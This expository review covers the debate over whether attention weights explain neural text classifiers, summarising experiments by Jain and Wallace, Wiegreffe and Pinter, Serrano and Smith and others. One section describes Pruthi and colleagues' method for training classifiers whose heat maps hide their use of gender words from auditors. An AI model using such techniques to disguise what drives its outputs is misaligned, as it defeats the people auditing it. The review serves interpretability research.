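The formula for $\hat{y}$ makes these results less surprising. Suppose "waste" has a score of −9, "was" a score of −5 and "movie" a score of 0, and their attention weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average is −5. Giving all the attention to "was" also yields −5, so the prediction is the same. A real review has far more weights, and they only have to satisfy one equation to leave the output unchanged. The equation only has to hold approximately, and when a classifier is confident, the tolerance rules out very little. For example, an output of 0.01 with a tolerance of 0.01 can go as high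 as 0.02, which allows any average score below about −3.9.

In a recurrent network, "was" can also naturally have a strongly negative score, since the hidden state at "was" can contain information about "waste". The two heat maps may then point to the same evidence, stored at two positions. The two explanations would then conflict less, but a reader still couldn't rely on the heat map to identify the word responsible.

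### The diabetes records

When the network predicted diabetes from the diabetes records, however, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the optimiser could not find very different weights that preserved the output. It found such weights easily when the network predicted no diabetes.

Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words in a record are near-certain signs of diabetes. Suppose that in a record of 1,858 tokens (the average length), five tokens score +10 and all the others score −2. With 90% of the attention on those five, the weighted average is 8.8 and the model confidently predicts diabetes. Shuffling the weights nearly always moves that attention to other tokens, and the average falls to about −2. In a record with no such tokens, every word scores about −2, so it makes no difference how the attention is distributed. A negative prediction rests on the absence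 of these tokens, so there is no particular word for a heat map to highlight.

These positive predictions are the clearest case in the paper where the attention weights matter, but the rank correlation (τ) between attention and the gradient did not identify them. It was 0.38 for the positive class and 0.47 for the negative. Only a handful of the nearly 2,000 ranked tokens matter, so τ mostly reflects the order of the rest. This is a better argument against the correlation test than any general complaint about noise.

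Jain and Wallace call the diabetes task an exception to the rule. It was one among their datasets, but classifiers are often used for similar tasks, where a few words are enough to detect the target.

### Two objections to the altered weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter made two conceptual objections to the shuffling and the search. The first was that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, because a trained component computes them from the hidden states and its parameters were learned together with those of every other layer. Jain and Wallace removed that dependence by setting the weights at will, separately for each text. They therefore showed that the final layer would give the same output for other weights, but not that any network of this design would produce those weights.

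Jain and Wallace had granted that the attention component might be very unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. How much this matters depends on what the experiment is for. The claim that the prediction was negative *because* the attention was on "waste" implies that the prediction would have been different if the attention had been elsewhere, and changing the weights directly is a fair way to test that. But when the altered weights are offered as an equally good explanation of the same network, it is a serious problem if the network would never have produced them. To address this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to attend to different words.

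Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second explanation doesn't refute the first. A long review might contain four damning sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it as negative. An explanation that cites the second sentence is still true even if another could cite the fourth. They were not surprised that alternatives turned up, since so many weights combine into one number. They noted that it was harder to shuffle the weights without changing the model's output on the CNN questions, which have the widest choice of answers.

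Jain and Wallace had also anticipated this objection. They answered that when several explanations are available, a model ought to highlight all of them, though they accepted that others might be satisfied with a sufficient one. Wiegreffe and Pinter are clearly right about the four damning sentences. The case of "was" is harder for them, because nobody would accept that word as a sufficient reason for calling a review negative. Their argument does establish that non-uniqueness by itself proves little. Showing that a particular heat map is wrong requires showing that the words it highlights did not matter, and a more direct way to do that is to remove those words.

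### Removing the most attended item

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, a study independent of Jain and Wallace's, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they again summed to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. They left the hidden states alone, so they were testing a more modest claim than Jain and Wallace were. The claim was that the weight on "waste" indicates how much the hidden state there matters, even if that hidden state is a mixture of many words.

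Their datasets were questions from Yahoo Answers, classified into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, classified into five or ten ratings. One of their designs has two layers of attention, the first over the words in each sentence and the second over the sentences. They altered only the second layer. For comparison, they removed a random sentence. The table shows the percentage of texts with each result for the recurrent version of this design.

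| Dataset | Only removing the top sentence changed the decision | Only removing a random sentence did | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The sentence with the highest attention weight matters more than a random one, so the weights carry some information. But removing it usually leaves the decision unchanged, even though these texts average only 4 to 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith found the same in all 24 combinations of dataset and design they tried, with removal of the top item changing between 4.5% and 41.4% of decisions. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over a text, so a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic. In those cases, an unchanged decision is not evidence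 against attention.

A finer measure than changed decisions gave a similar picture. Serrano and Smith also compared how far each removal shifted the whole output distribution. When the random item had the larger effect, its weight was usually close to the top one, which is reassuring. But even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. If $c$ is the weighted average of the hidden states, then removing item $i$ and rescaling the other weights changes it by

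$$c' - c = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(c - h_i)$$

A weight of 0.4 makes the fraction 0.67, which is large, but the product is still small if $h_i$ is close to the average.

To deal with redundant evidence, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time until the decision changed. If attention ranks items by importance, removing them in order of attention weight should change the decision in fewer removals than any other order. They compared removing items in random order, by attention weight, by the gradient of the classifier's top probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of that gradient and the weight.

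The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The product order often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order.

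The gradient has an advantage in this test because it estimates the effect of changing a weight, which is what the test does. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates the effect of removing the item, so the product could be expected to do well. Attention did better when the test was limited to the single top item. Removing the item with the highest attention weight changed more decisions than removing the item with the highest gradient in 14 of the 24 models, but removing the item with the highest product changed more decisions than attention's top item in all 24. In the recurrent IMDB model with one layer of attention over words, for example, removing the top item changed 14.6% of decisions when items were ranked by attention, 11.0% by gradient and 18.5% by product. Attention weights are therefore of some use for ranking items, but they leave out the information the gradient provides.

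Serrano and Smith were also surprised by how many items they had to remove. For some models and datasets, at least half of the texts kept their original label until nearly all items had been removed. This happened most in recurrent networks with attention over words. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that combined each word with only its two neighbours on each side, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, decisions changed even sooner, and attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better. The same contrast appeared in Jain and Wallace's averaging networks, with different data and a different test, which supports their suspicion that the hidden states are the main source of the problem.

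Counting changed decisions misses some effects. A sentence might make the model less confident in a four-star rating without changing the rating. Serrano and Smith also point out that the method would not transfer easily to translation or language modelling, where nearly any change to the attention weights alters some word of the output.

### Whether the classifiers needed attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter questioned the choice of tasks. They trained the same recurrent classifiers with all attention weights fixed and equal, so that the network averaged its hidden states. Compared with equal weights, learned attention raised the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01 on three datasets: from 0.960 to 0.964 on AG News, from 0.934 to 0.942 on the hockey and baseball posts, and from 0.822 to 0.831 on the SST sentences. The gain was larger on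 IMDB (0.879 to 0.902) and the anaemia records (0.899 to 0.938), and largest on the diabetes records (0.706 to 0.775).

They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", dropped the two news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case. If a classifier does as well without learned weights, being able to rearrange them without consequence is little evidence about attention in general. Jain and Wallace found that rearranging the weights did matter on the diabetes task, where learned weights helped most.

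The baseline shows that some network can do the task without learned attention, but the network under study may still have come to rely on it. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested these two cases separately by making the weights equal either from the start of training or only when testing a network that had learned its own. The table gives their results for one type of attention. The first column is the normal score, and the others are the change from it, in percentage points of accuracy, or in BLEU for translation.

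| Task | Normal score | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

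On IMDB, a network trained with uniform attention weights scored 0.8 points lower than one with learned weights, but removing the learned weights after training lowered the score by 6.3 points. Trained classifiers therefore depend on their attention weights more than the uniform baseline implies. On AG News both losses are tiny, and Wiegreffe and Pinter seem right to set that dataset aside.

Vashishth and colleagues pointed out the much larger losses in the lower half of the table, which they explain by how a network computes the weights. When there is only one text, the network computes each word's weight from that word's hidden state and a set of learned constants, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. They argue that attention then works as a gate that scales each hidden state, and shouldn't be expected to reflect the reasons for a prediction. When there are two texts, or when a model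 is translating word by word, the weights also depend on something outside the text they apply to, such as the question or the words translated so far.

A gate can still be informative. If it gives "waste" a high weight and "the" a low one, the weights are some evidence of how the network treats those words. The experimental contrast is a stronger argument, but for the sentence pairs the result follows almost automatically from the network's design. In the SNLI design that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the final layer receives only a weighted sum of hidden states from the first sentence, and the second sentence can affect the answer only through the weights. Equalising them therefore hides the second sentence completely, and accuracy fell to 33.9%, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers. This shows that the network needs the weights, but not that the words with high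 weights are the ones that matter. The translation result is more informative, because the translator lost a third of its score even though it still received an average of the source sentence.

Jain and Wallace's correlations also conflict with the idea that gating is the whole explanation. If it were, attention should agree with the gradient much better on tasks with two texts than on tasks with one. In their recurrent networks, however, the correlations for SNLI were similar to those for film reviews, and those for the question-answering sets were lower. Vashishth and colleagues did find a closer link between weight and importance on two-text tasks, but they measured it by removing the item with the highest weight, as Serrano and Smith had done. Attention may pick out the most important word well in these tasks but rank the rest badly, a possibility Jain and Wallace had left open.

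Vashishth and colleagues also showed people texts with the three most attended words marked and asked whether those words were relevant to the prediction. Half of the texts had their original weights and half had shuffled ones. With the original weights, the annotators found the words relevant in 84% of the film reviews and 98.5% of the bAbI stories. After shuffling, the network still classified 84% of the reviews correctly, but answered only 24% of the bAbI questions correctly. The attention weights for a film review can thus look sensible to people while having little influence on the prediction. In one review, the top three words were "great", "too" and "bad". The reviewer liked the film and was sorry that it wasn't out on home video. The highest weights fell on words that express opinions for and against, and the prediction depended on how the rest of the network used those words.

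### Which of the conclusions hold

In the abstract of *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace write that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations". Their experiments don't support a claim that general, and their closing discussion is more qualified. It calls the explanatory value of attention questionable at best, particularly with a complex encoder. They had not tested translation, because they thought people seldom ask for explanations of translations. They had also tried only a handful of attention designs, mainly on recurrent networks, and expected that others might behave differently. Shuffling attention weights does far more damage in transformers than in a recurrent film-review classifier.

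In a recurrent classifier, a high weight on a word is not good evidence that the word was responsible for the prediction. This narrower conclusion has held up well. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections are reasons not to treat the rearranged weights as equally good explanations, but they aren't evidence that the original weights explain the prediction. Vashishth and colleagues set out to defend attention, but they agree that it fails as an explanation when the input is a single text, which is where attention heat maps had become popular.

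In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter cautioned against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encouraged researchers to test attention on their own task and model. Some researchers now do this. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and explains its predictions by its attention over the case's sentences. The paper cites both sides of the dispute and checks how the predictions change without the most attended sentences. Serrano and Smith's results suggest making this check stricter by also removing random sentences and, separately, those that the gradient ranks highest. Removing the most attended sentences can easily change the predictions more than removing random ones, but still less than removing those ranked highest by the gradient.

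## Training classifiers to attend to different words

No trained network had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative heat maps, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second classifier, with its own encoder and attention component, to make the same predictions as the first while attending to different words. This classifier has to use one set of parameters to produce the alternative attention weights for every review, including reviews outside the training data.

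### The training objective

We can call the ordinary classifier the base model ($b$) and the second one the adversary ($a$). For each text, training the adversary minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is a prediction and $\alpha$ a set of attention weights. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two heat maps are identical, and grows as the adversary gives weight to words that the base model nearly ignored. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of a different heat map. At $\lambda = 0$ the adversary only copies predictions, and as $\lambda$ rises it gives up more accuracy in the copying to move its attention further away. The true labels don't appear in the objective at all.

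Wiegreffe and Pinter tried many values of $\lambda$ on four datasets. For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose attention differed from the base model's by an average JSD of at least 0.4.

| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, adversary | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
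| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Two heat maps that agree on 42% of the weight and put the other 58% on entirely different words have a JSD of 0.40. On IMDB, the adversary's predictions differ from the base model's by 0.014 on average. With $\lambda = 0$, they differ by 0.011, so training the adversary to attend to different words adds only about 0.003.

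Even so, these adversaries produce less extreme heat maps than Jain and Wallace's search found for single texts. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's example, a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept several words above 0.1. The search also reached a much larger JSD for the same change in predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call its result "a considerable exaggeration" of how easily attention can move.

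That is fair, but their full results show that adversaries can diverge further than those in the table. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the IMDB adversary reached a JSD of 0.615 and still had an F1 of 0.905. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it reached 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 fell only to 0.885, about what the classifier scores with equal weights. On the diabetes records, a JSD of 0.646 brought F1 down to 0.690, below the score with equal weights. Attention is therefore harder to change without hurting performance on the diabetes task, where learned weights help most, than on film reviews.

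### Eight random seeds

A different heat map is surprising only if ordinary training would not have produced it. To see how much attention weights vary under ordinary training, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the standard classifier eight times from different random starting values and compared the weights.

The attention weights hardly changed from one seed to another on SST, but on the diabetes records they varied a lot when the prediction was "no diabetes". It is therefore easy to find another heat map for such a prediction by retraining the network. The variation agrees with Jain and Wallace's conjecture that a negative prediction rests on the absence of telltale words.

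The comparison makes the single-text search look less impressive, but it does little to support attention as an explanation. If two hospitals trained the same classifier on the same records, they could get the same negative prediction with quite different heat maps. Stable weights don't guarantee that attention explains a prediction either. The weights were stable on SST, yet an adversary could move its attention a long way on that dataset with almost no change in predictions.

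### What a second network can prove

Two classifiers may agree on nearly every review while their attention heat maps highlight different words. Whether this discredits either heat map depends on the premise that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. If the premise holds, a faithful method must explain both models alike, so attention is not a faithful explanation. Without it, the classifiers may have reached the same answers through different reasoning, and each heat map could accurately describe its own classifier.

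Tutek and Šnajder (*Staying True to Your Word*, 2020) repeated the experiment and found it hard to draw conclusions from the results. The adversary has to copy the base model's predictions, including its mistakes. They think this pushes it towards the same patterns in the data, and so towards similar attention. So a failure to find adversaries with very different attention might be a product of the method. They also note that a high JSD doesn't show whether the new heat map is a reasonable alternative or nonsense.

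To tell these apart, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word alone, and fixed the attention weights in advance for both training and testing. Weights that are higher on informative words should help this network. The table gives its F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
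| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDB, the base model's weights raise F1 from 0.863 to 0.905, and the adversary's lower it to 0.700. Calling every test review positive would score about 0.67, so the adversary's weights must fall mostly on words that reveal little by themselves. Anaemia is the only dataset where the adversary's weights do as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that such records contain a handful of telling words that are hard to avoid, and that this adversary stayed closer to its base model (a JSD of about 0.58, against more than 0.61 elsewhere). The second reason seems weak because the gap is so small. The adversary's weights also do better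 than equal ones on the diabetes records. So their summary, that adversarial weights are "usually completely incapable" of guiding the simpler network, fits the two film-review datasets but not the hospital records.

The base model's weights carry information about which words matter for the task, and a network with a different design can use that information, so the weights aren't arbitrary. But this doesn't prove that they explain the LSTM's own decisions, because the LSTM could be relying on something else. The weights may also carry information about context. An LSTM that has read the whole review can give "good" a low weight in "not good", which would help the word-by-word network even though it processes "good" without seeing "not". This may be why the network did better with the LSTM's weights than with its own.

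The result for the IMDB adversary deserves more discussion than it got. The adversaries in this test all had $\lambda = 0.001$, and the IMDB one was an accurate classifier, with the F1 of 0.905 mentioned above. Its attention weights work in an LSTM but are nearly useless in a network that processes each word separately, probably because the LSTM's hidden states at the attended words contain evidence from elsewhere in the review. If so, this is a complete, trained network whose heat map highlights the wrong words, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about shared reasoning.

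*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) provides some support for this reading. Wen and colleagues grouped hidden states by attention rank (the most attended state of every text, then the second most attended, and so on) and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. In LSTMs with the same type of attention as Wiegreffe and Pinter's, the rankings by attention and by information agreed closely, with a weighted Kendall's τ averaging 0.92. Training adversaries on seven datasets lowered τ by only 0.02 to 0.09. The adversaries thus still attended to informative hidden states, even where the diagnostic suggests that the words at those positions were uninformative. Wen and colleagues consider their results encouraging for attention, but they acknowledge that they haven't connected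 the hidden states to the input words, and interpreting a heat map requires that connection. They also failed to train adversaries with different attention for question answering and sentence-pair tasks, where networks depended most on their attention weights in Vashishth and colleagues' experiments.

### Removing gender words from the heat map

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary moves its attention anywhere, as long as it is away from the original. Someone who wanted to mislead an auditor would have a narrower aim. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to put almost no attention on chosen words while continuing to use them. They added a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

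$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_t\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of forbidden words in the text. The penalty is zero when they get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1.

Pruthi and colleagues built or chose tasks in which the forbidden words are useful, so that they could tell from a classifier's accuracy whether it still used them. In the first task, the classifier read a short biography and decided whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers greatly increased the imbalance by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. The forbidden words were gender indicators such as "she" and "Mr". In the second task, the label was the gender of the pronouns in a Wikipedia biography. For the third, the researchers attached an irrelevant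 Wikipedia sentence to each film-review sentence and forbade the entire review. In the fourth, the classifier predicted from a reference letter whether a graduate school had accepted the student, with the student's rank and percentile forbidden.

The table shows results for LSTM classifiers, with $\lambda = 1$ for the penalised ones. "Attention" is the average share of attention weight on forbidden words. All figures are percentages.

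| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Attention | With penalty: accuracy | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | under 0.01 |
| Gender of pronouns | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| Review plus Wikipedia sentence | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| Reference letters | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | under 0.01 |

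In the first two tasks, the forbidden words almost disappeared from the heat map and accuracy didn't fall. The penalised classifiers scored well above classifiers that weren't given those words, so they must still have been using them. Pruthi and colleagues call the third task the exception because accuracy dropped by 16 points. The reference letters look like another exception for the LSTM. With the penalty, its accuracy was 74.2%, no better than without the rank and percentile, so it may have stopped using them.

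BERT could still do all four tasks, including the film reviews, where accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.2%. Because an auditor might inspect the heads one by one, Pruthi and colleagues in this version penalised the largest share of attention that any head gave to the forbidden words. That share fell from 96.2% to under 0.001%.

They then examined how the information still reached the prediction. When they set the attention on every pronoun to zero in the LSTM trained on pronouns, it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already carried the pronoun's gender into the hidden states of neighbouring words. A simpler classifier, which applies attention directly to word vectors, has no such connections, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. In that classifier, training had lengthened the pronouns' vectors enough to make up for their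 tiny attention weights, a change that a heat map of the weights would not show.

Even in translation, training could move attention away from the correctly aligned source words. In an English-to-German model, a mild penalty cut the attention on these words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A strong penalty cut the attention to 1.1% and the BLEU score to 20.6, still better than the 18.5 achieved with equal attention weights. On artificial tasks such as reversing a sequence, where the input word that determines each output word is known exactly, some models shifted their attention one or two positions to the side and others put it all on the first hidden state, depending on the random seed.

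To test whether the highlights would fool people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 highlighted biographies for each of three classifiers. One was an ordinary classifier, one was an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and one was trained with the new penalty. All three were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and none of the other two classifiers' predictions.

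The students also rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary heat maps scored 3.00, the penalised ones 2.67 and the adversary's 1.00. The adversary's scored lowest because they usually highlighted a single uninformative word. Its objective encourages this, since the KL divergence is largest when all the attention is on the word the base model attended to least. The penalised classifier still highlighted words like "medicine", so its explanation remained convincing.

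Only three students judged the explanations, though they agreed almost perfectly. It is also unknown how many individual predictions gender influenced. The answer that gender had no influence is certainly wrong overall, but it may be right for many of the biographies, because a classifier without gender words is already right 93% of the time. The training results are the stronger part of the paper. They establish that, in an audit, a low weight on "she" does not show that a classifier ignores gender, at least if whoever trained it had a reason to hide its use of gender. They are much weaker evidence about a classifier that nobody tried to manipulate. In the ordinary classifier, half of the attention was on gender words, and the students mostly drew the right conclusion.

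### Tying hidden states to their own words

If hidden states that contain other words' information are the trouble, one could train them not to drift so far from their own words. Tutek and Šnajder did this. They argue that a sentiment classifier has no incentive to remember which word it read at a given position, because only the final label counts. They tried several remedies. One, which they call tying, adds a penalty on the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of the word at that position:

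$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $\delta$ the strength of the penalty. Another gives the LSTM a second task, borrowed from BERT, of guessing words that the researchers have masked.

They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained classifiers, as Jain and Wallace had done. The table shows the F1 score (in per cent) with the original weights and, in brackets, the change after shuffling.

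| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

The predictions become much more sensitive to which words receive attention, with a small loss of accuracy. A simpler remedy, attaching the word's vector to its hidden state, made little difference on most datasets.

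Tutek and Šnajder also measured what the classifier would predict if all the attention were on one word. In the ordinary AG News classifier, the average word would give the correct class a probability of 0.887. Nearly any word, even "the", could therefore be enough to predict the article's class, so it is unsurprising that other heat maps gave the same prediction. Tying lowered the average to 0.615, where a neutral word would score 0.5. On SST, the average fell from 0.712 to 0.586.

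The drops after shuffling probably exaggerate the improvement. Once most words are close to neutral, a slight shift can push nearly every text into the same class, and F1 collapses. In one anaemia classifier with tying, equal weights reduced F1 from 91.0 to 0. Sensitivity to the weights also shows only that the predictions depend on them. The highlighted word is more plausibly responsible for a prediction when its hidden state resembles the word, but Tutek and Šnajder didn't check this by deleting words. They call their methods "by no means" foolproof. In a preliminary test with deeper LSTMs, ordinary classifiers became even less sensitive to shuffling, and the remedies often helped less.

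Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, modified classifiers by multiplying each word's contribution by a learned score that depends on the word but not its context. They then ranked the words, deleted the top one from the text and counted how often the decision changed. With one common type of attention, the score improved rankings by the product of the attention weight and its gradient: deleting the top word changed 8.2% of decisions in the ordinary classifiers and 11.3–12.6% in the modified ones. But it slightly worsened rankings by the attention weights alone, which are what a plain heat map shows, with the share of changed decisions falling from 5.4% to 4.3–4.8%.

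### The verdict under each definition

Much of the disagreement between the two 2019 papers is about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite researchers who see an explanation as a plausible reconstruction of a decision, like the reasons people give for their own actions after the fact. Assessing a heat map by that standard means asking people whether they find it plausible, which neither paper did. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if an explanation must instead identify the words responsible for the output, as Jain and Wallace required, it matters whether a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction.

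On a conference poster, Wiegreffe and Pinter list conditions that should hold if attention is a faithful explanation. Attention should be necessary for good performance, trained models with similar predictions should not vary much in their attention, and the weights should help a network that sees words without context. The results for the ordinary IMDB classifier are mixed. Its weights do help such a network, but attention is only modestly necessary, since equal weights do almost as well, and models with similar predictions do vary much in their attention.

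Plausibility is a weak test, however. Students in Pruthi and colleagues' study gave a misleading heat map nearly the same rating as an accurate one. Tutek and Šnajder's definition of faithfulness has a similar weakness, because it requires the weights to favour the words a human reader would consider relevant. A classifier that relies on gender would therefore fail their definition if its weights revealed that reliance.

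Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (*Is Attention Explanation?*, 2022) reviewed the papers that followed the exchange. They found that these papers used different tasks, networks and definitions, often without citing one another, and concluded that how to evaluate faithfulness remained an open question. One of the approaches they favour is to train attention to match words that people have marked as important. Several studies report that this also improves accuracy. Such training makes heat maps more plausible by design, but it does not ensure that they are faithful. Pruthi and colleagues' penalty works in much the same way.

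Other reviews were just as cautious. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) attributes the dispute to varying definitions and inconsistent tests of faithfulness. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the debate unlikely to end soon. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) found that neither side had a solid theoretical basis and worked out the mathematics for a classifier with a single attention layer. They concluded that methods based on gradients, or on changing the input, reveal more than attention weights do. One reason is that attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against a verdict. In their example film review, all the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only two, neither of them attention, showed that it counted against a positive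 verdict.

By 2026 some researchers had moved from arguing about attention in general to testing it in each model. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared the attention that a fake-speech detector gave its inputs with the effect of removing them. The two were clearly correlated in one test condition (0.62) but not in another (−0.28, not statistically significant), although the attention map was equally stable in both. In the second condition, one set of inputs consistently drew attention, but the detector made fewer errors when that set was removed.

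Such tests can also be too easy to pass. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting irregular time series, removed either the three most attended variables or the three least attended. Removing the least attended had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. That conclusion is premature without a comparison with gradients, like the one Serrano and Smith made.

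## Changing attention patterns in transformers

Jain and Wallace found that shuffling the attention weights of many recurrent classifiers had little effect on their predictions. Shuffling might affect a transformer more, because it has many heads, its later layers build on the outputs of earlier heads, and information can move between positions only through attention.

Experiments on transformers have tested whether attention patterns predict, cause or explain a model's behaviour. A pattern predicts behaviour if seeing it helps someone forecast what the model will do. It causes behaviour if changing only the pattern changes what the model does. It explains behaviour if it shows which information the model used and how, which also requires knowing what the head outputs. Small models trained on strings of brackets are a good place to start, because researchers know the correct rule.

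### Many patterns for one rule

In a Dyck language, brackets must close in the right order, so "[()]" is a valid string and "([)]" is not. The next closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attended to that opening bracket, which suggested that transformers learn to work like a standard parser.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can solve this task with very different attention patterns. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who estimated the information in LSTM hidden states.) In their main proof, Wen, Liu and colleagues assume a two-layer transformer whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on the bracket's type and depth, which is the number of brackets open at that point. They then ask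 what the second layer's attention must do for the model to predict correctly at any length.

Suppose we insert the pair "()" into a string many times. The pair closes itself, so it should not affect which bracket may come next. But if each copy adds something to the attention output, enough copies will swamp everything else, and the model will lose track of the bracket that is still open. The two halves of a pair must therefore cancel. If position $i$ gives the opening bracket a score of $s_{io}$ and the closing bracket a score of $s_{ic}$, then

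$$e^{s_{io}}\, v_o + e^{s_{ic}}\, v_c = 0$$

where $v_o$ and $v_c$ are the two brackets' value vectors, with each vector's mean subtracted. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It requires the two vectors to point in opposite directions, and it fixes the ratio between the two attention weights. It does not fix how much attention one pair gets compared with another, so a great many patterns satisfy it.

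One of them is completely uniform attention. If "(" and ")" write opposite vectors in the string "[()", equal weights on all the brackets make those two cancel, leaving only the contribution of "[". The MLP can then determine that "]" is the only closing bracket allowed. The heat map would be a row of equal squares, which wouldn't show that the model keeps track of nesting. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

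A proof that such solutions exist leaves open whether ordinary training finds them. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head from 40 random starting points and compared their second-layer patterns on the same string of 16 brackets. The squared difference between two models' patterns averaged 2.20 (2.27 for models without information about position), against an average of 2.85 for two random patterns. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training, but most did not attend the way a parser would.

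The patterns agreed much better, with an average difference of 0.24, when the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth. The proof uses this same setting, so training can settle on a much narrower range of patterns than the task allows. Even then, the patterns changed with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded type and depth.

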